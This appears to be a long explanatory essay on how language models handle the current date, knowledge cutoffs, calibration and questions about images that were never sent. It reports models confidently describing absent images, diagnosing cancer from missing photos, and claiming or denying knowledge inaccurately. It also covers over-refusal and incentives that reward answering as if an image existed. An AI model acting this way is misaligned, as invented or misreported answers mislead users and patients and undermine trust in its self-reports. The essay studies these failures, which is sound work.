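Base models aren't good at following instructions, so the researchers gave them unfinished texts instead of questions. One was "Write a story. Story: The year is", which makes a fictional year likely. Some of the 15-year scatter may therefore come from the prompts, which weakens the comparison with the base model. The comparison between the two Stanford copies isn't affected, because both answered the same questions. The study measured certainty through probabilities and agreement between answers, and didn't count hedging words such as "probably".

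### Certainty where there is nothing to know

A request for a random number has no correct answer, so a strong preference for one number can't reflect knowledge. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random integer from 1 to 30 and calculated the probability of every possible answer. He measured the distance from an even distribution as

½ Σ |p(n) − 1/30|,

which is the share of the probability that would have to move to make all 30 numbers equally likely. It rose after post-training in all 15 pairs of models that he could compare. For OLMo2-7B it went from 0.06 to 0.52. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, it went from 0.135 to 0.966, and the probability of 17 rose from about 3% to 99.96%.

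The base model's favourite number didn't predict its favourite after post-training. Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17 before post-training and gave 15 a probability of 99% afterwards. Ansari concludes that post-training makes a model concentrate on one answer without teaching it which one to favour. The copy of OLMo2-1B trained on examples without years fits this conclusion, since it settled on a year that those examples couldn't have supplied.

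The narrowing also affects ordinary text. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) estimated how many plausible next tokens a model has to choose from. Post-training reduced the number two- to fivefold, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Base models narrowed in a similar way when given the first few words of an assistant's reply, so Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training mainly steers models towards predictable continuations they had already learned. This could explain the answer 2021, which must have come from pre-training.

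It is less clear whether supervised fine-tuning alone makes models overconfident. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that it shouldn't, because this training scores a model by the probability the model gives to the example text. If a model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence improves that score. Of three related Mistral models they compared, the base model and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the third, which had also learned from people's or models' preferences between pairs of answers.

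But Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that supervised fine-tuning harmed calibration. They fine-tuned models on examples from Tulu 3, the collection behind OLMo2's fine-tuning, and tested them on multiple-choice exam questions. The two results may be compatible, because the theory predicts good calibration only on material that resembles the training data.

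The current year is an extreme case of this difference. If most fine-tuning examples that mention a current year give it as 2023, a model that assigns 2023 a high probability predicts those examples well. The model is overconfident if it still assigns that probability when people use it in a later year.

### Two routes inside the model

The Stanford researchers also looked for the parts of OLMo2-7B that produce each year. For the verb test, they ran the model on two prompts, such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2035, there", and copied one small component of its internal activity from one run into the other. If that component carries the information that determines tense, copying it should change "was" to "will".

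The researchers found such a component at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22. Copying a randomly chosen component gave the expected tense in only 14% of cases, which is the share of pairs where the tense wasn't supposed to change. In the early layers, they could also copy the component from sums such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is". This worked much less often in later layers, so the model seems to process all year-like numbers the same way at first and separate dates from other numbers only later.

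To find which parts of the model affect the stated year, the researchers set each part's output to zero at one token and in five neighbouring layers at a time. The parts that mattered differed between "What is the current year?" and "Current year:", and between questions about the year and questions about today's date. In the verb test, the same method consistently picked out the early layers at the year and the later layers at the last word.

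This is weak evidence for separate mechanisms. The position that most affected the stated year was often the first token of the prompt, whatever the word was. Language models direct a lot of attention to the first token, so switching it off may just disrupt them in general. Different wordings could also reach the same stored year by different routes.

### Trying to change both years

After ordinary fine-tuning, OLMo2-1B's stated and implied years are nearly the same. They come apart when someone tries to update the model. The researchers tried four ways of doing this:

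- The system prompt gave the target year, for a model whose fine-tuning had included such prompts.
- Fine-tuning used examples with shifted years.
- A weight edit, which alters a small part of the weights to replace one association with another, targeted the phrase "The current year is".
- A different weight edit targeted the link between years and verb tenses.

In this table of results, each cell gives the stated year and then the implied year:

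| Target | System prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | Edit of the stated year | Edit of verb tense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

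The researchers tested the system prompt with every target year from 1900 to 2250. The stated year was exactly right in 94.6% of the 351 cases, but the implied year was right in only six (1.7%) and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Models also have to learn to use a date in the system prompt. A copy without that part of the fine-tuning stated the right year in 50.7% of cases, with an average error of almost seven years.

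The weight edits are the best evidence for two mechanisms. Editing the stated year moved it to all eight targets but left the implied year between 2020 and 2023. Editing verb tense brought the implied year within six years of every target but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. In patients, neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and take it as a sign that two abilities depend on different processes. The inference is less secure for weight edits, because an edit trained on one kind of sentence might not affect another kind even if both normally rely on the same information.

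Shifted fine-tuning came closest to moving both years. With a target of 2041, the stated year was 2041 and the implied year 2040. But the implied year is only the first year at which the more probable tense changes, so the researchers also calculated the average of −log p over the years from 1900 to 2250, where p is the probability the model gave the correct tense. Lower is better, and a model that always gave both tenses 50% would score 0.69. The 2041 model scored 1.24, so it must have strongly favoured the wrong tense for many of the years tested.

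With a target of 2223, the implied year has the reverse problem of hiding a partial success. It stayed at 2022, but the average score was only 0.31, which adds up to about 109 over 351 years. Even if all of that came from the 201 years from 2022 to 2222, the average score there would be at most 0.54, and the average probability of the past tense would be at least e^−0.54, or 58%. So the past tense was, on average, more likely than not across two centuries that would be in the future if the current year were 2022.

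Past target years were harder to reach. For 1988, 2005 and 2008, shifted fine-tuning left the implied year at 2020, possibly because changing a text's dates doesn't change its content. An example about smartphones still describes smartphones when its date becomes 1988. Text written in the target period may work better. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A program that estimates when a text was written then dated the model's prose to about the right period. However, they describe this test as insensitive, and it measured general style, not verb tense.

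### Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5

To see whether larger and newer models do better, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the system-prompt test on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. They couldn't fine-tune or edit the largest of these with the computers they had. The table gives the share of the 351 target years that each model matched exactly:

| Model | Stated year | Implied year |
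| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The researchers conclude that prompting can't reliably change the implied year, and none of these models matched both years reliably. But the results are more mixed than those for OLMo2-1B. The largest Qwen model chose verbs that fit the prompt exactly for more than half of the target years, so pre-training can't have fixed its implied year permanently. Two of the smaller models matched the implied year more often than the stated one. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since Qwen3.5 9B did far worse on the implied year than the 2B version. The test also counts a miss by one year as a failure, so it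 may understate how far the implied year moved.

### The year that a model's facts fit

A model's factual answers can fit yet another year. Kopelman's patient C was similarly inconsistent, since the leaders he named didn't fit the year he gave.

The Stanford researchers asked OLMo2 about 18 recurring events and offices, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics. The answer "PyeongChang" implies that the current year is between 2018 and 2021. The models' answers implied different years. The base models gave an up-to-date answer to 4% of the prompts, an answer that used to be correct to 81%, and an invented one to the rest.

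After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of these questions, but they answered "2023" to every question about the current year. Fine-tuning had evidently made them more careful about recent events than about the date, although the answers to both kinds of question depend on when someone is asking.

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, found a clearer pattern with about 20,000 questions that each had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. LLaMa2, an older Meta model, had training data up to September 2022, but its answers fitted 2019 best. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned it on answers that were correct for 2022, without mentioning any date, and its score for that year on new questions improved by up to 62%. They had chosen examples that the model could already sometimes answer correctly, so the gain probably came largely from the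 model giving more recent facts that it had already learned. Fine-tuning can therefore update which facts a model gives, but nobody has shown that it also changes the model's verbs.

### Does the leftover year cause errors?

The largest model in the Stanford study has 27 billion parameters, and most of the attempts to change both years used a model with one billion. Much larger commercial models might handle a date in the system prompt more consistently, as the largest Qwen model did. The tests work mainly in whole years, so a model could pass both and still be wrong by 11 months.

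van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test whether a leftover implied year leads to errors that matter to users. It might cause a model to write "In 2025 there will be" in a report dated 2026. It might also help explain why Gemini 3 could have the correct date in its system prompt and still treat the present as fiction.

Google DeepMind's experiment with Gemini 3 Flash is evidence against that second possibility. Some copies of the model doubted the date and others didn't, but all of them started from the same weights, so they presumably had the same implied year before fine-tuning. An old implied year was evidently not enough to cause the doubt, though it might still make a model more prone to it. Researchers could test this by editing the weights of a model that doubts the date to move its implied year forward, then checking whether it doubts the date less often.

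## Asking models how far their knowledge reaches

A language model could estimate the current year if it knew when its training data ended. But models are often wrong about how much they know, both by claiming too much and by denying that they know things they answer correctly.

Much of the evidence comes from finance. An analyst who wants to use a model for forecasting may first backtest it by asking it to predict past events and comparing its predictions with what happened. The backtest isn't valid if the model learned the outcomes in training. Analysts therefore use only events after the developer's stated training cutoff, ask the model what it knows, or tell it to answer as of a past date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinDendro, a test of these three safeguards.

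### One inflation figure, asked four ways

FinDendro contains 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. They include 1,353 monthly figures such as inflation and mortgage rates, 540 share prices, and 333 monthly outcomes of Federal Reserve interest-rate policy. One of the facts is that consumer prices rose 3.0% in the year to June 2023. A model gets four separate prompts about it, without web access:

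- The first asks for the figure and offers 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%.
- The second asks the model to recall the figure. Each value appears twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess, which makes eight options.
- The third asks the model to predict the figure. Each value again appears twice, once as an outcome the model already knows and once as a prediction.
- The fourth repeats the third but begins "Assume that today is May 31, 2023."

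Many economic figures barely change from month to month, so a model could get them right by repeating the previous value. Qian and colleagues therefore excluded a figure from the accuracy score if the option closest to the previous month's value was correct. This removed 47% of the numerical facts. The June 2023 inflation figure stayed in because inflation had been 4.0% in May, and the closest option to that, 3.4%, is wrong.

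Interest rates stayed unchanged in 78% of months, so the researchers scored these facts by averaging the accuracy for rises, cuts and unchanged months. A model that always answered "unchanged" would then score only a third. This left 1,340 controlled facts, on which blind guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

### Claiming too little and too much

GPT-5 got 76% of the controlled facts right when simply asked. Counts from Qian and colleagues imply that it claimed to know only about 45% of those facts in the recall prompt. Across all 2,226 facts, it claimed to know 38%, so comparing that figure with the 76% somewhat exaggerates the gap.

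The accuracy figure also includes lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses blindly at the rest, its accuracy is

a = k + 0.27(1 − k), so k = (a − 0.27) / 0.73.

For GPT-5 this gives 0.49/0.73, or 67%. The same calculations for the other large models give a rather different picture from the raw accuracy:

| Model | Right | Known, allowing for guesses | Claimed | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it denied knowing |
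| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 45% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 36% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 29% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 22% | 52% | 58% | 29% |

Qian and colleagues describe GPT-5, DeepSeek and GPT-4o as knowing more than they claim. For DeepSeek and GPT-4o, lucky guesses could account for most of the difference. Correcting for guessing is rough, since a model may rule out two of the four options and guess between the others. But after the correction, GPT-5 still clearly claims too little and Llama far too much. Two smaller Qwen models were worse than Llama, claiming to know about 70% of all the facts but getting only 36–37% of the controlled ones right.

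DeepSeek claimed to know about as many facts as it actually knew, but it was often wrong about which ones. It was right 65% of the time when it claimed to know and 48% of the time when it denied knowing, so its denials didn't reliably show what it didn't know.

GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then chose the correct value, $55.51, as its guess. It claimed to know only 5% of share prices but got 59% of the controlled ones right. Llama, by contrast, claimed to know 53% of figures such as inflation but got only 32% right. Perhaps post-training taught GPT-5 to disclaim exact share prices in general, regardless of whether it had retained a particular one.

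GPT-5 was much better at judging where its knowledge stopped. It denied knowing nearly all the controlled facts from after that point, and its guesses about them were right only 33% of the time. But when it denied knowing earlier facts, its guesses were right 75% of the time. The lawyer in Schnider's hospital also had some general insight into her memory but failed to apply it to particular beliefs, although she was too sure of them and GPT-5 was mostly not sure enough.

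### Where Llama 3.3's knowledge ends

To find the end of a model's knowledge, Qian and colleagues compared its accuracy over time with its accuracy b for 2015–2020. They put the boundary at the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stayed above

0.27 + ½(b − 0.27),

which is halfway between chance and the earlier level. A model that was right 61% of the time for 2015–2020 would reach its boundary when its accuracy fell to 44%. They defined the end of a model's claims as the last quarter in which it claimed at least half as often as before.

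Llama 3.3's knowledge ended in the second quarter of 2021, but its claims of knowledge extended seven quarters further, to the first quarter of 2023. Meta, its developer, gives December 2023 as the cutoff, ten quarters after the measured boundary. A lower threshold left Llama's gap at six or seven quarters but increased GPT-4o's from one quarter to six.

However, Llama could answer many questions about the period in which it was overclaiming. *LLMLagBench* asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The models answered in their own words, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 2. On the benchmark's leaderboard, Llama 3.3 averaged 1.43 for 2021 and 1.38 for 2022. Its scores fell sharply in March 2023 and reached zero in October.

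Llama claimed to know economic figures up to about the time its knowledge of the news began to run out. It may have claimed to know a figure because it knew about the period, even if it had no memory of the figure itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku can make a similar mistake when it recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact.

In a third test, *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) found yet another boundary by asking models how the stock market had moved in particular months. It set the cutoff at the last month for which a model recalled the outcome in more than 10% of attempts. For Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3, this was December 2023, the cutoff Meta states for both models. The seven quarters therefore measure how far Llama's claims to know exact figures extended beyond the figures it could recall. They don't show that it had no information about those years.

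### Stated, self-reported and measured cutoffs

Asking a model directly for its cutoff works well for some models and badly for others:

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Drops in news scores | End of economic knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 | Spring 2021 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | Early 2023 |
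| GPT-5 | September 2024 | October 2024 | June and October 2024 | Summer 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | Not tested |

An answer that matches the developer's stated cutoff date isn't good evidence of self-knowledge. Llama may have learned "December 2023" as a fact about itself, since the date fits neither its news scores nor its economic knowledge.

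GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, both understated and overstated how far its knowledge reached. It put its cutoff about two years before its news scores dropped, but declined only 32% of the questions about events after the drop. Its average score on those questions was 0.19 out of 2. Its stated cutoff was therefore a poor guide to which questions it would answer. Similarly, the models tested by van Adrichem and colleagues could state one year while using verbs that implied another.

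September 2021 was also the cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave that date in some of its answers too. Both models that gave this date may have been repeating what older chatbots said about themselves in text that later became training data. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) similarly reports that models' descriptions of their own behaviour fit other models about as well as they fit the model giving them.

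A single cutoff can also hide large differences in how well a model knows different periods. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on news up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The share of questions it declined rose across these periods from 29% to 47% and then to 95%. *LLMLagBench* suggests that such partial cutoffs may come from separate stages of training, such as a first stage with data up to early 2023 and later updates with less data.

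But models from nine developers, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, show a drop in February 2023, and it seems unlikely that so many companies ended a stage of training with the same month's data. The questions may have become harder, or less news text may have been available, which would fit with websites blocking data-gathering programs after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro show no such drop, so the information was available to at least some developers.

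The news scores also help explain why Gemini 3 insisted that it was 2024. Gemini 3 Pro's stated cutoff is January 2025, but it knew almost no news from that year. On the *LLMLagBench* leaderboard, it averaged 1.57 for November 2024, 0.63 for December and 0.14 for January 2025.

Anthropic gives a separate date for reliable knowledge, which makes some allowance for thin recent data. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that date is January 2025, six months before its training data end. Even a reliable-knowledge date can be too late for a particular task. In Jia's stock-market test, Claude Sonnet 5's recall stopped three months before its "reliable" date, and GPT-5.5's stopped in June 2025, six months before its stated cutoff. Seven models in that test had an official date and a measurable boundary. Recall stopped early for five of them, on time for one and a month late for one.

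### Answering as of a past date

When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as of a past date, its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed, from 76% to 75%. Told that it was 31 December 2020, GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing price for the following month but "predicted" $55.51. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero without any loss of accuracy, while DeepSeek's rose from 37% to 46%.

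The prompt asked GPT-5 to answer as it would have on a day when nobody knew the price, so its denials here are not simply false. But a backtest would count its correct answers as successful forecasts. GPT-5 got 82% of its supposed predictions right for the period it knew about, but only 39% of the dated questions about the period after its knowledge ended.

An instruction can sometimes keep later knowledge out of an answer. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three models with prompts that told them to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. When asked about facts that had since changed, such as who was president, the models gave the older answer about 82.5% of the time. When a later event affected the answer only indirectly, they left out its effect just 19% of the time. For example, a model told that its cutoff is 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020,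 because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after that cutoff. Next month's share price is probably harder still, because the model has no older answer or regular schedule to rely on.

It is unclear whether reasoning helps. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave the expected answer to about 71% of the indirect questions, far more than the models without reasoning. But *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models were worse at imitating ignorance on 477 forecasting questions.

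A past date can even lead a model to draw on memories that don't fit the question. Jia gave models real economic data with the date moved by 66 months and asked for market forecasts. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to predict falls when the false date belonged to a crisis, such as late 2008. The difference in predicted falls between crisis and calm months was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the forecasts by false date than by true date.

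### What a multiple-choice claim measures

FinDendro's options include the correct value, and recognizing $55.51 among four prices is easier than producing it, so GPT-5 might be unable to give the price in a conversation and still pick it out of a list. The options also don't let GPT-5 answer "probably". Most people wouldn't say they knew something if they were only 75% sure, so some of GPT-5's denials may reflect a strict standard for the word "know". This would fit its 95% accuracy when it did claim to know.

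The claims also depend on the wording. Changing the prompt from "recall" to "predict", with matching changes to the options, raised GPT-4o's claims from 20% to 33% and Llama's from 48% to 63%, but hardly changed GPT-5's. The models' knowledge was the same under both wordings, so a single percentage can't describe GPT-4o's or Llama's estimate of its own knowledge.

Offering an option to abstain can affect a model's answers. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added the option "Unknown" to true-or-false logic questions, and accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Adding "Cerulean" instead had nearly the same effect, and one model chose it as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Without the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions on which they had chosen it. Since guessing would get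 50% right, they probably knew the answer to only about a third of them. Adding "Unknown" to questions with four options had little effect, but none of these formats matches FinDendro's, where half the options deny knowledge.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) warns that confidence in free-form answers can differ substantially from confidence over a few fixed options, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. Overclaiming also occurs outside multiple choice, since GPT-OSS-120B kept answering questions about events it didn't know when it could have written "I don't know". Free-form tests are less useful for detecting underclaiming, because a model that writes "I don't know" gives no guess that could show whether the denial is true.

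### More doubt or better doubt

Models can underestimate their knowledge as well as overestimate it. If training made GPT-5 randomly withdraw some of its claims to know a fact, about 95% of the withdrawn claims would concern facts it gets right. For Qwen3-8B, which was right on only 38% of the facts it claimed to know, 62% would concern facts it gets wrong. The same training would therefore make GPT-5's self-reports less accurate and Qwen's more accurate. Tests that reward guessing may explain why models answer too often, but they don't explain why GPT-5 denies knowing facts it gets right.

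Training a model to abstain on questions it can't answer is more selective, but *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that models trained this way may decline to answer too often or continue to make things up. Ling and colleagues found that their models' overuse of "Unknown" emerged through instruction tuning, a part of post-training.

Models that know more aren't always better at judging which facts they know, either. GPT-4o was the best at this of the models in FinDendro, although GPT-5 knew about twice as many facts. Among facts from the same period, GPT-4o was 39 percentage points more accurate on those it claimed to know than on those it denied knowing. The difference for GPT-5 was 18 points.

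## Descriptions of images and files that were never sent

People with Anton's syndrome insist that they can see, although damage to the visual cortex, at the back of the brain, has made them blind. They make this mistake even though it seems much easier to tell whether one is seeing anything than to tell which share prices one remembers. They describe the clothes of a visitor standing silently in front of them, usually wrongly, and when they walk into furniture they may blame bad light or missing glasses. The Roman philosopher Seneca wrote about a woman called Harpaste who didn't know she had gone blind and kept asking to move because her rooms were too dark, though nobody knows what caused her blindness.

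The syndrome takes its name from the Austrian neurologist Gabriel Anton, who in 1899 described Ursula Mercz, a 56-year-old seamstress. She had lost her sight without noticing, yet she was upset by a much milder problem, her trouble finding words. This counts against the idea that such patients can't bear to admit they are ill, since Mercz freely admitted one of her problems.

Anton thought the damage had cut the visual areas off from the rest of the brain. A person with damaged eyes still has a visual cortex that can register the darkness, but Mercz had lost the part of the brain that would have registered the loss. This explains why a patient doesn't notice the blindness, but not where the descriptions come from. In 1995, Georg Goldenberg and colleagues described a patient who had lost almost all of the primary visual cortex but could still form mental images, some of them prompted by sound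 or touch. They argued that the patient mistook these images for sight. Many patients also have memory problems or confusion from the same strokes, which may be why they don't realize they are blind even after walking into furniture.

A language model that accepts pictures receives each one as a series of tokens in its context, alongside the text. If an upload fails, those tokens are missing, usually without any sign that something was lost. The missing signal resembles Anton's explanation, but the model still has access to its whole context, which contains only text.

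### Two hundred questions without pictures

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories including X-rays, number plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. They sent the questions without any images to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On average, the models answered confidently more than 60% of the time. The models included GPT-5, which OpenAI had tested on questions with missing images before releasing it.

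The answers were detailed. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number, BYR 3342, and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 identified the tissue on a microscope slide as kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle, and each listed the structures that supposedly proved its answer. Gemini 3 Pro described a newspaper as Spanish at one setting and as Chinese at another. Sampling several answers would often expose inventions that vary like this.

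Asadi and colleagues call this the mirage effect. The model is wrong about what the task contains, which they distinguish from ordinary hallucination, where a model understands the task correctly but adds false details. The model's answer may be right, much as a confabulating patient may happen to give his correct age, but the description supporting it is still invented.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect. When the researchers added the instruction "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", most models gave confident answers 90–100% of the time. The instruction was meant to keep the models close to the evidence, but it made errors more common, probably because it implied that there was evidence. The models noticed missing images more often in the companies' own chat products than through the programming interface, but putting "Number of attachments: 1" before the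 question produced similarly high rates of confident answers in both. That line is false, so the prompt is partly to blame, but a person whose letter mentioned an enclosed photograph would not describe the photograph if it were missing.

The 60% figure also depends on the scoring. GPT-5 checked whether each reply mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty, and counted replies that did neither as mirages. This method would include confident general answers that described no image and exclude invented descriptions that contained a word like "probably".

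The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, and told it that an image was attached when none was. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma, other cancers and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours. A user whose photo of a mole failed to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis.

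The test doesn't show why this happens. The prompt asked for a "final diagnosis", which encourages a model to name a disease. Medical writing also describes scans in detail mostly when they show something wrong, so a model that produces likely text would tend to describe abnormal scans. The researchers ran this test on only one model, and others may be less biased towards disease.

### Right answers without the image

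Models can do surprisingly well on tests of image understanding without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues gave four models six such tests and found that, without images, they kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. The counts they publish for GPT-5.1 on three of the tests allow a correction for lucky guesses:

| Test | Right with images | Right without | Right by chance | Share kept | Share kept, above chance |
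| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 20% | 71% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 20% | 67% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 25% | 63% | 45% |

The last column is

(accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance).

The correction matters most for yes-or-no questions, which one of the six tests used. A model that got 70% of those right with images would get about 50% right without them by guessing at random, which is 71% of its original accuracy.

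Asadi and colleagues also state that every model's accuracy without images was higher than its gain from adding them. Their own counts for the microscopy test don't fit this claim, since Gemini 3 Pro got 32% right without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points. But even after these corrections, GPT-5.1 got about half of its above-chance accuracy from text alone.

Much of this must come from the way people write test questions. The researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the large models that were given the X-rays, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned which answers tend to go with which questions. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones, so a convincing account of what an X-ray shows is poor evidence that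 the model used the X-ray.

### What happened when GPT-5.1 was told to guess

To find questions that don't need their images, test designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without mentioning it. They gave GPT-5.1 the same questions both ways, telling it in the first condition that "the image has been removed for this question" and asking for its best guess.

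Accuracy fell on all three tests. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better in 23 when the prompt didn't mention the missing image, better in five when told to guess, and equally well in two. The drop is unlikely to be noise, because if the two prompts were equally good and the subjects independent, a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen about once in 1,100 times.

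This result is strange because the guessing prompt gave the model more accurate information about its situation. Patients with blindsight report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but they often do much better than chance when asked to guess what is there, because some visual information still reaches the brain. GPT-5.1, by contrast, had no visual information in either condition, so the difference can only come from how it used the text.

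Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model answers in two ways. When told that the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from what the question explicitly states. When it assumes the image is there, it constructs a plausible one, drawing on associations that it doesn't use in the first case. For example, a question about a chest X-ray may mention a patient's age and cough. A model that describes a typical X-ray for such a patient may then arrive at the typical diagnosis, which a question writer is also likely to choose.

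This is plausible, but the experiment changed several things at once. The guessing prompt also told the model to "write your reason for the chosen answer". A model that has to give a reason may prefer an answer it can defend from the question over one based on a pattern in how people write tests. That could lower accuracy even if the missing image made no difference.

The guessing prompt was also contradictory, because the researchers added it to instructions that still told the model to answer from the image. It may also have made familiar questions look less familiar. Gemini 3 Pro did better on two of the tests when the prompt named the test, which suggests that some of its accuracy comes from training on those questions or similar ones. GPT-5.1's prompts named the test in both conditions, but a sentence about a removed image would rarely have accompanied those questions in training. Small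 changes to a prompt can lower accuracy for irrelevant reasons, as happened when Ling and colleagues added the meaningless option "Cerulean" to logic questions.

Another possibility is that the word "guess" led GPT-5.1 to reason less. Comparing the length of its reasoning in the two conditions would be an easy way to check.

A better experiment would vary the two main changes separately, using prompts that mention the missing image, ask for reasons, do both or do neither. It could also tell the model that there is no image but ask it to imagine a likely one before answering. If that restored the lost accuracy, it would show that the model can benefit from imagining an image without treating it as real. Asadi and colleagues call their account of the mechanism inferential, and they ran this comparison on only one model.

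Tests can reward a model for acting as if a missing image were there. On the microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 would have scored 44% by doing this, less by openly guessing, and nothing by pointing out that the images were missing. Kalai and colleagues described the same incentive for factual questions. Asadi and colleagues suspect that training has a similar effect, because a model that gets credit for the right answer can learn to ignore the image whenever the text is enough.

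### Admitting that the image is missing and diagnosing anyway

A model can also detect that an image is missing and still report on it. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a "skin mole" that he never sent. The prompts stated that one image was attached, and most also gave the patient's age, sex and race. The models had to fill in a form with fields for whether an image was present, the diagnosis and the reasoning. They could leave the diagnosis empty. Each model answered each prompt 100 times, for 11,700 replies in all.

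When the prompt didn't describe the patient, Claude always declined to diagnose the mole. When it described a 65-year-old white man, Claude entered melanoma 94 times out of 100. In 62 of those 94 replies, Claude wrote in its reasoning that there was no image. One diagnosis was a suspicious lesion "concerning for melanoma, pending dermoscopy" (examination with a skin microscope).

The "image present" field also contradicted the reasoning. Claude marked an image as present in all 100 replies, including the six where it declined to diagnose. The format may be partly responsible. Vohra lists the diagnosis before the reasoning, and a language model writes from beginning to end. If Claude filled in the form in that order, it had already entered melanoma when it wrote that it had no image. Forcing Claude to use the form also disabled the reasoning text it could otherwise have written first.

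For each model, Vohra examined the combination that produced the most diagnoses. Whether Claude or GPT-5.4 looks worse depends on what counts as an error:

| Model and described patient | Diagnosis entered | Entered, but missing image acknowledged | Entered, without acknowledgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7, white man of 65, mole | 94% | 62% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4, Black man of 32, chest X-ray | 77% | 0% | 77% |
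| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Black woman of 32, chest X-ray | 3% | 0% | 3% |

Claude does worse than GPT-5.4 if every diagnosis in the form counts as an error. Asadi and colleagues excused any reply that mentioned the missing image, which put Claude at 32% and GPT-5.4 well above that. Their count is more useful when a patient reads the whole reply, since the patient would probably notice the warning. The first count is more useful when hospital software copies only the diagnosis into a record and leaves the warning out.

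These are also each model's worst cases. Averaged over all 36 combinations of patient and image, GPT-5.4 entered a diagnosis about half the time, Claude about 4% of the time and Gemini less than 1%. Claude declined almost everything but failed badly on a few prompts. Its errors on the mole disappeared when Vohra wrote "skin lesion" instead of "skin mole" for the same 65-year-old man, and it declined all 100 times. The same substitution in GPT-5.4's most affected skin prompt hardly changed its results.

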